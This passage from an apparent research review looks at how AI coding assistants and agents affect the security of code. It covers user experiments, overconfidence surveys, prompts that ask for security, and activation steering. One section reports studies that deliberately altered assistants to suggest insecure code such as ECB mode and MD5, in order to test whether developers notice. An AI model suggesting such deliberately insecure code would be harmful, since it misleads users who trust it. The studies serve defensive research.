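The difference in tasks better explains that contrast. Perry and colleagues also saw no harm on their own C task, even though the participants and the assistant were the same as on their other tasks. On the C task, the assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so both groups were largely writing their own code. The assistant in Sandoval's experiment did write usable C, but its bugs were about as frequent as the students' own.

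Encryption and signing also depend heavily on the choice of library, and the assistant in Perry's study often chose the wrong one. Password storage in a Python web application is a more familiar task, and many tutorials show a proper hash that a model or a person can follow.

More than 90% of the solutions in every group of Jost's experiment were open to cross-site request forgery, which left almost no room for a difference between the groups. That flaw accounts for a fifth of the security score, so the average score makes any benefit from Gemini look smaller than it was on passwords.

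Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, blame many of the contradictory findings in this field on inconsistent methods. They recommend giving people and models identical instructions and environments, and judging security only for code that works. Jost and Asare judged only working code, while Perry also included code that didn't work. This difference doesn't explain Perry's result, because the gap between people with and without an assistant is just as clear among answers that worked.

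The participants differed in experience and in the conditions they worked under. Perry's participants were mostly undergraduates who had about 11 to 14 minutes for most tasks. Sandoval's students had two weeks, and Jost's freelancers had two days and a client to satisfy. People with more time can check a suggestion against other sources, and many of Jost's freelancers said they did.

Dropouts and exclusions may also have affected the results. In Sandoval's experiment, only 58 of the 105 students who signed up submitted code. Jost and colleagues excluded people who had used the wrong tool and did not score solutions that failed to work. These steps removed 39% of the people assigned to free Gemini, but only about 20% of those in each of the other groups. If the removed developers were weaker than average, the free version's score makes it look better than it should.

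### Why no significant difference doesn't mean no difference

All these experiments were small for what they were meant to measure. If an assistant really reduced the share of people who write secure encryption from 43% to 21%, an experiment with 14 people in one group and 33 in the other would detect the drop at the 5% significance level only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 70 people in each group. Small experiments that do find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

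Jost and colleagues planned for 159 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but scored only 138. Their confidence interval for the odds ratio with free Gemini runs from 0.88 to 1.93. The true effect could therefore be slightly harmful, absent, or large enough to nearly double the odds of avoiding a flaw, so the result does not establish that free Gemini makes no difference.

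*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial of how easily people can maintain AI-assisted code, had 75 participants in the relevant phase and treats its non-significant findings as evidence against large effects only. The same caution applies to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, which reports no significant security gain for 44 professionals with Copilot.

Showing that two groups are practically equal requires a margin set in advance and a confidence interval that lies entirely within it. Of the four experiments, only Sandoval's had such a margin, and only for harm. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that assistants of that period had the same large effect on security across all tasks and users. The best estimates suggest moderate harm on some tasks and moderate benefit on others.

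### No controlled test of current agents

There appears to be no published controlled experiment on how the coding agents of 2026 affect the security of the code people produce. The four experiments above tested assistants that suggested code or answered questions, and the newest of those assistants was a version of Gemini that Google's later models have surpassed. With current agents, people write even less of the code themselves and have more of it to check.

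The closest experiment measured understanding instead of security. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variation of tic-tac-toe for the web. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

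In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students with an AI agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Beginners with the agent submitted programs as accurate as those of stronger programmers, but understood them less well. Students who pasted the instructions into the prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. If security review depends on understanding the code, agents could weaken review even as the code improves. This is an inference, because the study did not look for security flaws.

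Two other recent studies cover parts of the question. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), each participant repairs two vulnerable programs by hand and two with AI help, and hidden tests check for repairs that only seem to work. This design could measure how AI affects fixing known flaws, but not how it affects writing new security code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them use AI assistants on security tasks. This can show how people work with AI, but not how they would have done without it.

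*SWE-chat* (2026) draws on real sessions with coding agents. In 41% of cases, agents had written more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. The paper reports that agent-written code introduced more vulnerabilities, but users chose which work to give an agent. If they gave it larger or less familiar jobs, the extra vulnerabilities might come from the work rather than the agent.

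A control group without AI is also becoming hard to find. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people from their control group for using AI anyway, and 34 of the 47 whose solutions they scored would have liked its help. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot, partly because people who are told not to use AI often break the rules. Future experiments may therefore have to compare different kinds of AI help, which would make it harder to tell whether people are better off without any.

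## Whether non-experts can tell that their code is insecure

The experiments so far graded the code that people ended up with, but the harm from insecure code also depends on whether those people can tell that it is insecure. Non-experts here are people without security training, including many professional programmers as well as people who can't program.

### What a non-expert has to go on

Non-experts can judge a program only by whether it runs, how it reads and what the assistant says about it. If these are the same for secure and insecure code, non-experts will be equally confident in both and unable to tell them apart, whichever assistant they use.

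Bayes' rule shows how much someone learns from seeing a program run:

odds of secure after it runs = odds before × P(runs if secure) / P(runs if insecure)

Suppose a quarter of the programs written for some purpose are secure, and 90% of both the secure and the insecure ones run. The fraction is then 1, so a program that runs still has a 25% chance of being secure. A program that runs can even be slightly less likely to be secure, because secure code has to reject some things, such as a certificate with the wrong name, and a small setup mistake can make it reject everything. If only 80% of the secure programs run, but 90% of the insecure ones still do, a program that runs has a 23% chance of being secure. In practice the fraction depends on the type of flaw, but most of the flaws in the earlier sections don't affect ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues, who found that most of the working code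 in their benchmark was insecure, argue that organisations using agents for sensitive work should require a security review.

The clarity of the code doesn't help non-experts much either. Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, surveyed 105 people who write software, about half of them students, hobbyists and others who did not call themselves professional developers. Respondents ranked clarity as the most important factor for security when they review AI-written code, ahead of the absence of known vulnerabilities. Clear code helps a reader who knows what it should contain, but leaving out a hostname check makes a program shorter and, if anything, clearer, and only someone who expected the check will notice that it is missing.

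A non-expert's remaining option is to rely on the assistant's own comments about the code. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) separates a model's confidence that code works from its confidence that code is secure, and warns that models can attach high confidence to vulnerable code. This is still the weakest step of the argument, because assistants sometimes do warn about bad code and approve good code.

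The argument is about whether non-experts can tell secure programs from insecure ones, not whether they distrust AI-written code in general. Someone who distrusts all of it will be right about every insecure program but still won't know which programs to fix or what to change in them.

### Two Java tasks, with and without Copilot

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* studied how well professional developers judge their own code. Mousavi and colleagues, who had earlier measured GPT-4's misuse rate, hired 44 freelancers with at least a year of Java experience and did not require security knowledge. Each did two tasks, one with Copilot and one without, in a balanced order. They had two hours in total, could search the web, and knew that the researchers would check whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

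One task was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's consent, through Google's version of OAuth. Two reviewers independently checked every working or nearly working program by hand and agreed almost perfectly. After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The table shows the results for the 22 people in each condition. The ratings are converted from the published percentages.

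| | Connection, with Copilot | Connection, without | Google login, with Copilot | Google login, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 22 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Average time for the task | 14 min | 26 min | 23 min | 62 min |
| Fully secure programs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Author agreed it was secure | 14 | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Author was neutral | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Author disagreed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

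None of the programs was fully secure, but programmers agreed that they had solved the task securely in 62 of the 88 ratings and disagreed in only 11. At least four of the people who said they had solved the Google login securely without Copilot did not have a fully working program.

All 44 connection programs left out hostname verification, and three accepted any certificate. In 37 programs, the developer chose an outdated version of the connection protocol or did not specify a version.

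None of the login programs used a state value, which ties Google's reply to the program's request, or PKCE, which proves that the program collecting the authorisation is the one that requested it. None authenticated Google's side of the exchange. The programs also kept the application's secret unencrypted, in the code or in a file. Two programs, both written without Copilot, sent part of the exchange over an unencrypted connection.

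The score of zero out of 88 partly reflects a strict standard. A program that doesn't specify a protocol version may still get a safe one on an up-to-date computer, and a desktop program can't fully hide a secret from the computer's owner. Some developers may have meant "reasonably secure" when they agreed with the statement. The missing hostname checks are harder to excuse, because much of the purpose of a secure connection is to check who is at the other end.

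The ratings show that most of these developers were too confident, but they can't show whether more confident developers wrote more secure code. That would require comparing developers who wrote secure programs with those who wrote insecure ones, and no program in this experiment was secure.

### What happened when someone asked for a review

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately, and both had rated themselves as highly familiar with the relevant security protocol.

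One developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. Its first answer still contained all three connection mistakes. One of these was code that accepted every certificate, which Copilot advised replacing before real use. Copilot removed that mistake when the developer asked it to double-check the security. The other developer had a working login program and asked for a security review. Copilot recommended safer storage for credentials, among other things, but the developer ended the task without changing anything.

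Mousavi and colleagues then tried a review request that a user without security training could send. They added "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the end of each of the 38 chat sessions that they still had.

Copilot helped a good deal with the connection task. It corrected 13 of the 14 protocol-version errors and the only program that accepted every certificate. It added 42% of the missing hostname checks and recommended the check in 45% of the remaining cases, but didn't mention it for about a third of the programs that lacked it. For the login task, Copilot advised protecting secrets and tokens, but it never mentioned the missing state value, PKCE or authentication of Google's side.

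The assistant's comments carry some information, so a warning is worth taking seriously. But the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the code is secure, and a non-expert can't distinguish a complete review from a partial one. Someone who sent this message about a login program would get back sensible suggestions and have no way to know that they missed three known flaws. The suggestions might well raise their confidence more than the program's security, although the researchers did not ask the developers to rate the revised code.

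### More working programs, none of them secure

The most important result, in the first row of the table, is that the number of working login programs rose from 10 to 20 out of 22 with Copilot. The effect remained significant after the researchers controlled for the developers' background. The developers also finished much sooner with Copilot. None of the programs was secure, with or without Copilot, so Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs.

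The programs written with Copilot were individually no less secure than the others. They had much the same flaws, and none of them used an unencrypted connection. A study that compared only the flaw rates of finished programs would correctly report no difference. But a login program can expose someone's mailbox only if it works. Half of the 20 assisted programs would have had to be secure to keep the number of insecure working programs at 10.

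How much this matters depends on what people would do without the assistant. Some of the developers who failed to finish would have succeeded with more time and produced equally insecure code. Others might have hired a specialist, used a finished product or dropped the idea. A failing program also gives its author a reason to keep reading or ask somebody, which disappears once the program works. People who can't program would make almost no working login programs without AI, so almost all of their insecure programs would exist only because of it.

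Veracode warns about this effect of volume. It can occur even if assistants don't lower the quality of a given developer's code, as the experience view holds.

### Overconfidence without AI

The Copilot experiment suggests that developers also overrate their code when they work without an assistant. Across the two tasks, people agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. They said their code was insecure three times with Copilot and eight times without it, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on the ratings. More than half of the people without Copilot also failed to finish the login program, which is an obvious reason to doubt their code. Perry and colleagues did find higher confidence among people with an assistant, so the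 evidence on whether assistants raise confidence is mixed.

Older studies show the same overconfidence in developers working without AI. Sophos News (2019) reported an experiment in which 43 freelancers wrote code to store passwords. Eight of them used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key, and one of those eight said the result was "very tough to decrypt". Only 15 of the 43 used a salt. The researchers also found 16 examples of code obviously copied from elsewhere.

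*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers often failed to store passwords securely, even though they had considered an appropriate range of threats and claimed to be confident and knowledgeable. Asking them to write a specification first helped only a little. Considering the right threats is evidently not enough if developers can't tell whether their code protects against them.

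The objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that assistants created false confidence, but it doesn't weaken the argument about non-experts, which applies whoever wrote the code. Assistants let more people produce working security code, and with less knowledge, so more people may misjudge whether their code is secure.

### Awareness without the ability to check

All of those studies involved people who could program. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, of whom a third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. Respondents rated statements about code quality in general from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

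| Median agreement | No programming training | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust AI code that I don't fully understand | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| If there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
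| I sometimes give up debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the differences in the last two rows were significant. People without training were about as aware as professionals that AI-written code can be flawed, but they had more trouble doing anything about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only people in the untrained group said they never did. Fawzy and colleagues call this a gap between perception and action.

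This fits the distinction between general suspicion and the ability to tell secure programs from insecure ones. The professionals' advantage may be smaller for security than the survey suggests, because debugging usually starts with a visible error and a missing hostname check doesn't cause one.

The differences seem to come more from practice than from which group people belonged to. When the researchers adjusted for how long people had used these tools and how much they coded with and without them, the three groups no longer differed significantly. People who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-written code more often. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the groups, and the survey can't show that practice causes checking. But if it does, people who only program with an assistant may not develop the habit, and nearly half of the untrained group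 said they never coded without one.

All of this is self-reported, and professionals may overstate how carefully they check. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same team, used 518 first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, forums and similar sources. It also found that some people trusted the code uncritically, skipped tests or left the checking to the AI. Those accounts are not a random sample either, and people who write about vibe coding may differ from those who only do it.

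Experienced developers say they are wary. In the survey by Kudriavtseva and colleagues, 43% of respondents lacked confidence in the security of AI-written code compared with their own, and 25% were confident. The few who felt very confident were all juniors. Among students and learners, 23% rated themselves advanced at secure coding with AI, and none did without it. Among people with more than ten years of experience, 10% rated themselves advanced with AI, and 70% did without it.

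The researchers suspect that beginners overestimate themselves because they don't know about the flaws. This is plausible, but the beginners could also be partly right. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, the paid version of Gemini seemed to help people without security experience most. Kudriavtseva and colleagues had no code to compare the ratings with, so we can't tell from their survey which explanation is correct.

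### People who could tell but did not look

A small study of professional engineers suggests that ability is only part of the problem. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers about security, then watched them write code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose to add a page for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The instructions did not mention security.

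None of the 14 participants mentioned security in the first prompt, according to the abstract and most of the paper, although one passage says that only 12 left it out. Many had just explained in the interview what could go wrong with AI-written code, but knowing this evidently didn't lead them to ask the assistant to avoid it. Bappy and colleagues argue that assistants shift thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with the pressure to finish.

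Only two people found flaws that the task had not pointed out. One read the profile-update code and saw that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so any user could change anyone else's profile. A tester who updated only one account would not have noticed the problem. The other finished the assigned repair and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included the risk that someone could overload the service, which the engineer hadn't thought of. Several of the others said they were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

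The researchers had expected the results to depend on whether people learned their profession before, during or after the arrival of AI assistants. The two successful engineers came from different cohorts, and the one who found the profile flaw had less experience than several who missed problems. The paper concludes that experience did not reliably predict performance, but with only two successes among 14 people, who worked on different tasks, the study could hardly have detected such an effect. The study is better evidence that specific knowledge and the habit of asking can each help people notice flaws, and that neither is common.

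The study setting may explain some of the neglect. One engineer was satisfied with the result but said it would not have been acceptable at work. However, the interview had just reminded everyone of security, which should have made them more careful than usual.

### Experiments with deliberately bad advice

In most studies, a secure program could mean either that the developer caught the assistant's mistake or that the assistant made none. Two teams separated these possibilities by giving people assistants altered to suggest insecure code. Their results show how often people notice a mistake, but not how often unaltered assistants make one.

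*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) studied 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no assistant. All three groups could use the web. They had to write programs to encrypt users' social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's address by running a system command. All the programs worked except one person's encryption program.

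| Share of programs with the flaw | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes lines | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| ECB mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database query open to SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command open to injected commands | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The developers whose assistant wrote whole pieces of code used its insecure suggestion in 33 of 40 possible cases. They usually skimmed the code for its logic, and several just ran it and submitted it if the output looked right. One developer rejected the assistant's code for two tasks, but mainly because they weren't sure it would work.

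Trying to get code to run can lead a developer away from a secure choice. In one session, a developer who worked in cybersecurity and had the line-completing assistant first chose a sound encryption mode, but the program failed because of an unrelated, unfinished line. While fixing the error, the developer accepted the assistant's suggestion of ECB, a weaker mode, without question, and the program then ran.

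Twelve participants worked in cybersecurity, and eight of those had an assistant. None of the eight used a safe encryption key. Most of them knew about the dangers in general but not about good cryptographic practice, and they said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Two of the four who had the code-writing assistant avoided the command flaw, compared with one of six other developers. The groups are too small for a reliable comparison, but working in security did not by itself make people good at spotting bad cryptography.

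The developers without an assistant wrote much safer encryption, but they don't appear to have been better at judging its security. Several copied the same web example, which had a random key and an authenticated mode, and said that the official documentation recommended this mode. Eight avoided the command flaw because the library's default was safe and they never considered changing it. The only one who wrote a safe database query did so by accident while removing errors. Their advantage came mostly from better sources and a safe default, so an assistant with equally good suggestions could have helped them just as much.

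Code security also varied in this experiment, unlike in the Copilot study. Participants were most confident that they understood their code in the database task, where 26 of the 30 programs were vulnerable. In the encryption task, the group without an assistant wrote the safest code but was the least confident of the three groups. Understanding code is not quite the same as believing it secure, and the database task was also the most familiar. Still, confidence was often lowest where the code was safest, as one would expect if people judged by familiarity and ease.

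In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) later tested whether telling people about the problem helps. They gave 76 freelancers a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, an altered assistant suggested the broken hash function MD5. They also tried security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official password guidelines, all of which improved the developers' awareness of security.

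Even so, 32% of the developers who had been warned about insecure AI recommendations accepted a weak suggestion, wrongly thinking it secure and often expressing confidence in it. A warning prompts people to check a suggestion, but they still have to recognise a secure alternative. *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that explicit security instructions can steer developers who use AI towards secure results, which would leave them less to judge for themselves.

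## Whether asking for security makes the code secure

People who can't judge whether code is secure might still get secure code by asking for it. An employer can ask a developer, and a developer can ask an assistant. Researchers have tested both and found that asking usually helps, but people have to know that security is a concern before they can ask for it.

### Password storage before AI assistants

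In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely and said nothing about security to the other ten. Seven of the students who got the instruction at least hashed the passwords. None of the other ten stored them securely.

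The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, and later studies reused the scale. A solution earns one point each for hashing the password, adding a salt, using a long enough hash, using enough iterations, generating the salt randomly, making the salt long enough, and using a memory-heavy function such as Argon2. Six points meant good industry practice at the time. Four of the instructed students scored six, and nobody scored seven. The scale is lenient by current standards, since it gives the full point for 10,000 iterations of PBKDF2, far fewer than Whited's draft requires.

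Lack of knowledge about hashing doesn't explain the zeros. Half of the students used Spring, a framework with functions for secure password storage. All five uninstructed students who used Spring could explain hashing in an interview, but none had used hashing in their code. One instructed student couldn't explain hashing or salting correctly and still scored six, because Spring's functions did both. Most of the uninstructed students said the task hadn't required secure storage, or that they hadn't known it did.

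Naiakshina's team then doubled the sample. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, 14 of the 20 students who were asked for a secure solution attempted one, compared with 2 of the 20 who were not asked.

Some students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelancers for a similar task. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not. The difference was significant after correction (p = 0.03).

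Instructing freelancers to store passwords securely got them to try, but it wasn't enough to ensure they did it well. Hashing alone doesn't make storage secure. Only five of the 21 instructed freelancers scored six in their first submission, and five used the broken function MD5 without a salt. One uninstructed freelancer, asked afterwards to make the storage secure, replied "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes.

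In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) found that 36 company developers did better than students or freelancers. They wrote significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings, but being asked for security had a significant effect on them too.

### The same task with AI assistants

An assistant might provide the knowledge that many of these developers lacked. Yardim and colleagues therefore repeated the password task with 21 students in a laboratory and 80 freelancers online, randomly assigned to four groups. One group received no extra instructions, one was told to use an AI tool of their choice, one was told to store passwords securely, and one was told to do both. The groups that weren't told to use AI were still allowed to.

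The researchers collected the students' data between August and November 2023 and the freelancers' between February and June 2024. Of the 46 freelancers who used an assistant, 34 used ChatGPT, and others used tools such as Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. All of these tools now have much stronger successors.

The table shows the freelancers' results. When a first submission stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for a secure revision, so each group has an initial and a final score. The third and fourth rows are counts from the published results for individual participants.

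| | No instruction | Use AI | Store securely | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first submission | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Median score, first submission | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Scored 6 or more at first | 4 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Plain text at first | 15 | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| Average score, final submission | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

Both groups with a security instruction scored significantly higher on their first submissions than both groups without one. The researchers used a test based on ranks and corrected it for six comparisons. Their effect size r compares a random person from one group with a random person from the other:

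r = P(instructed person scores higher) − P(instructed person scores lower)

| Comparison | r | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Store securely v. use AI | 0.75 | 0.00009 |
| Both v. use AI | 0.63 | 0.0015 |
| Store securely v. no instruction | 0.53 | 0.006 |
| Both v. no instruction | 0.44 | 0.048 |

Security instructions therefore still work when people use AI. Yardim and colleagues also conclude that telling people to use AI did not weaken the security instruction, but their groups of 20 were too small to rule out a modest loss. The group given both instructions averaged 0.7 points less than the group given only the security instruction, though the difference was not statistically significant.

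Telling people to use AI did not by itself make their code more secure. None of the freelancers told to use it scored six at first, and 17 of the 19 with working programs stored passwords in plain text. In the laboratory, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt, a slow password hash, to one student among suggestions for making the program work. The student used every suggestion except bcrypt.

Developers also overestimate how well they would do without a security instruction. Of the 40 freelancers who were given one, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. In the two groups that weren't, only 6 of the 38 first submissions that worked hashed the passwords.

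### How much the assistants contributed

Yardim and colleagues also report that AI users did significantly better than non-users in the group given both the security instruction and an instruction to use AI (p = 0.014). By the published scores, the 13 users averaged 4.6 at first and the seven non-users 0.9. But the non-users had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them stored passwords in plain text, so they may have scored lower because they paid less attention to the task. In the group given only the security instruction, participants could choose whether to use AI, and users averaged 4.2 and non-users 3.7.

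Average scores on first submissions were also higher than in 2019, when freelancers averaged about 0.9 without a security instruction and 2.2 with one. Yardim and colleagues credit AI for the improvement. This is doubtful for people without the instruction, because those who used AI averaged 1.0 and those who didn't averaged 1.4. The newer study's freelancers also came from a different website and worked about five years later, when good advice on password storage may have been easier to find.

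A late request for security may work as well as an early one. After the researchers asked for a revision, the group with no initial instruction had an average final score of 5.2, the highest of the four groups. However, a client can make this request only after noticing that the passwords were stored in plain text. Even then, six of the 41 freelancers who received the request changed nothing, and most of those six thought the passwords were already encrypted or encoded securely.

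### Adding a security section to the prompt

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, tested whether asking a model directly for security has the same effect. He had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 build six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. The agent built each one twice from the same description, the second time with an added section of general security requirements based on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of the main risks to web applications. This section was the same for all six applications and did not point out the risks specific to any of them.

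Andročec examined the 12 programs with automated scanners and by hand, then reviewed every reported problem. This left 51 confirmed findings in the programs without the security section and 24 in those with it. In all six pairs, the program with the section had fewer findings. All 13 critical or high-severity findings were in programs without the section.

Two of those programs contained hard-coded secrets that would let an attacker forge a login, and three stored passwords in plain text. Like the uninstructed students of 2017, the model was evidently able to store passwords properly but didn't do so until the prompt required it.

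The drop from 51 to 24 probably understates the effect on the generated code. Both counts include problems that no prompt could have changed, such as excessive system privileges, because they came from the standard container in which Andročec ran the programs. However, the agent wrote each version only once, so chance could account for part of the difference. Andročec also made all the severity judgements alone.

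### Four hundred applications

Andročec then ran a much larger version of the experiment. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote 100 application descriptions and gave each one to two coding agents, with and without a security paragraph:

100 descriptions × 2 agents × 2 prompts = 400 applications

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The paragraph contained an instruction to follow best practice and a list of about nine specific protections, including salted password hashes using bcrypt or Argon2, secure session cookies, and access control that lets users act "only on their own resources".

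A finding in this experiment is a scanner report, not a vulnerability that a person confirmed. Andročec merged duplicates and removed 832 likely false alarms, leaving 6,721 findings. About half came from a passive scan of the running application, which mostly reports problems such as missing security headers.

The main result is a rate ratio from a statistical model that adjusts for the agent, the programming language and the complexity of the application:

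rate ratio = expected findings with the paragraph / expected findings without it = 0.65

The paragraph reduced findings by about a third (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.60 to 0.71). The effect was similar for both agents. Findings fell by about 40% in simple applications and by 26% to 30% in complex ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
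|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity flaws in outside packages, total | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Outside packages per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The one-third drop in findings doesn't measure the drop in risk, because part of it shows only that the agents followed the paragraph's instruction to include security headers, which the scanners count when missing. The drop of nearly half in high-severity findings in the applications' own code is better evidence that the code became safer. The experiment also can't show which part of the paragraph helped, because Andročec didn't test an unrelated paragraph of the same length.

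### Why the number of serious findings rose

The total number of high-severity findings went up, from 301 to 398. To meet the security requirements, the agents installed about twice as many outside packages, and some of these depended on other software with known flaws. Nearly all of these packages were in JavaScript applications, because the scanner for Python packages didn't report severity and no scanner checked PHP packages at all. For the 86 comparable pairs of JavaScript applications, the arithmetic is

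known flaws per application = packages per application × known flaws per package

without the paragraph: 4.49 × 0.487 = 2.19

with the paragraph: 9.87 × 0.398 = 3.93

Andročec points out that the number of flaws per package did not rise, so the extra flaws come from installing more packages. The total still matters, because the owner of an application has to deal with all of its packages. The practical danger is probably smaller than one would expect from the total, because the extra flaws were mostly in tools that help build the packages on a user's machine. Nobody checked whether an attacker could reach them.

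Three packages, including the JavaScript package bcrypt, accounted for all of the known flaws that came only with the new packages. Other packages offer the same kind of protection without these build tools, and 12 applications that used only such alternatives had no high-severity package flaws. The 67 applications that used at least one of the problem packages averaged 5.1. The agents chose the packages themselves, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a prompt should name a safe package as well as the protection required.

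Some of the new packages were unnecessary. Among JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those with the security paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% without it. The agents apparently treated requirements about passwords and cookies as features to build. A security request that doesn't fit the program can therefore add code that someone has to maintain and protect.

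### Changing the model instead of the prompt

CrypSteer changes a model's internal calculations so that the model makes safer choices without an instruction in the prompt. Researchers at the University of Auckland describe the method in *Many Repairs, One Direction*.

As a model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, which influence what it writes next. The researchers made 48,000 pairs of programs that differed only in one cryptographic choice, such as using a random key instead of a constant one. They ran both programs in each pair through a model and subtracted the insecure version's activations from the secure version's. The result is a direction in the model's space of activations that corresponds to changing the insecure choice to the secure one.

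Different repairs gave different directions, but these had something in common. The researchers gave every repair equal weight and calculated a single direction that pointed broadly the same way as most of them. While the model wrote a new program, they added a fixed amount of this direction at every step:

new activations = old activations + strength × shared direction

The tests covered five small downloadable models, four programming languages and ten types of misuse. The share of programs with the secure choice rose by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 had the largest gain, from 62.1% to 77.1%.

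The shared direction also helped with mistakes it was not based on. When the researchers left out all examples of one type of misuse and tested the model on that type, the average gain was still between 3.9 and 13.2 points. This matters for non-experts because nobody had to name the danger in advance. But an ordinary user can't apply the method to a model that runs on a company's servers, and the researchers have not tested it on large models. They also checked only the cryptographic choice each task was about, so a program that counted as secure could contain other flaws.

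### The cost in working code

CrypSteer raised the share of programs that were both secure and valid by only 2.3 to 9.7 percentage points, because validity fell slightly in four of the five models. Doubling the strength of its push towards security reduced validity further, and in four models it also reduced the share of programs that were both secure and valid.

Andročec's security paragraph did not increase the number of applications that failed to start, which was five of the 200 without it and three of the 200 with it. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds with the paragraph. Starting up is a weak test, however, because an application can start with half of its features broken. In SusVibes, where tests checked each feature properly, stronger security warnings made some working solutions fail.

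Andročec's applications were also new, while the agents in SusVibes had to add features to large existing projects. Andročec suggests that this explains why the security paragraph helped so much more than the warnings did. When an agent starts from nothing, an instruction can influence defaults such as how to store passwords or set cookies. In an existing project, somebody has already made those decisions, and the remaining flaws often depend on how the new code fits with the rest.

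### General and specific requests

The evidence is mixed on whether specific security requests work better than general ones. A general instruction roughly halved GPT-5.5's cryptographic misuse rate, and a list of specific mistakes removed all detected misuse. But in SusVibes, even naming the right type of flaw barely helped. Andročec cites a benchmark in which a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others, and a study of five models in which security prompts changed the types of flaws without significantly reducing their number.

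These results may differ because some instructions leave the model more to work out than others. "Use a random salt" specifies almost exactly what to write, while naming a type of flaw leaves the model to work out most of the solution. An instruction, general or specific, is likely to help most when the model can translate it directly into code.

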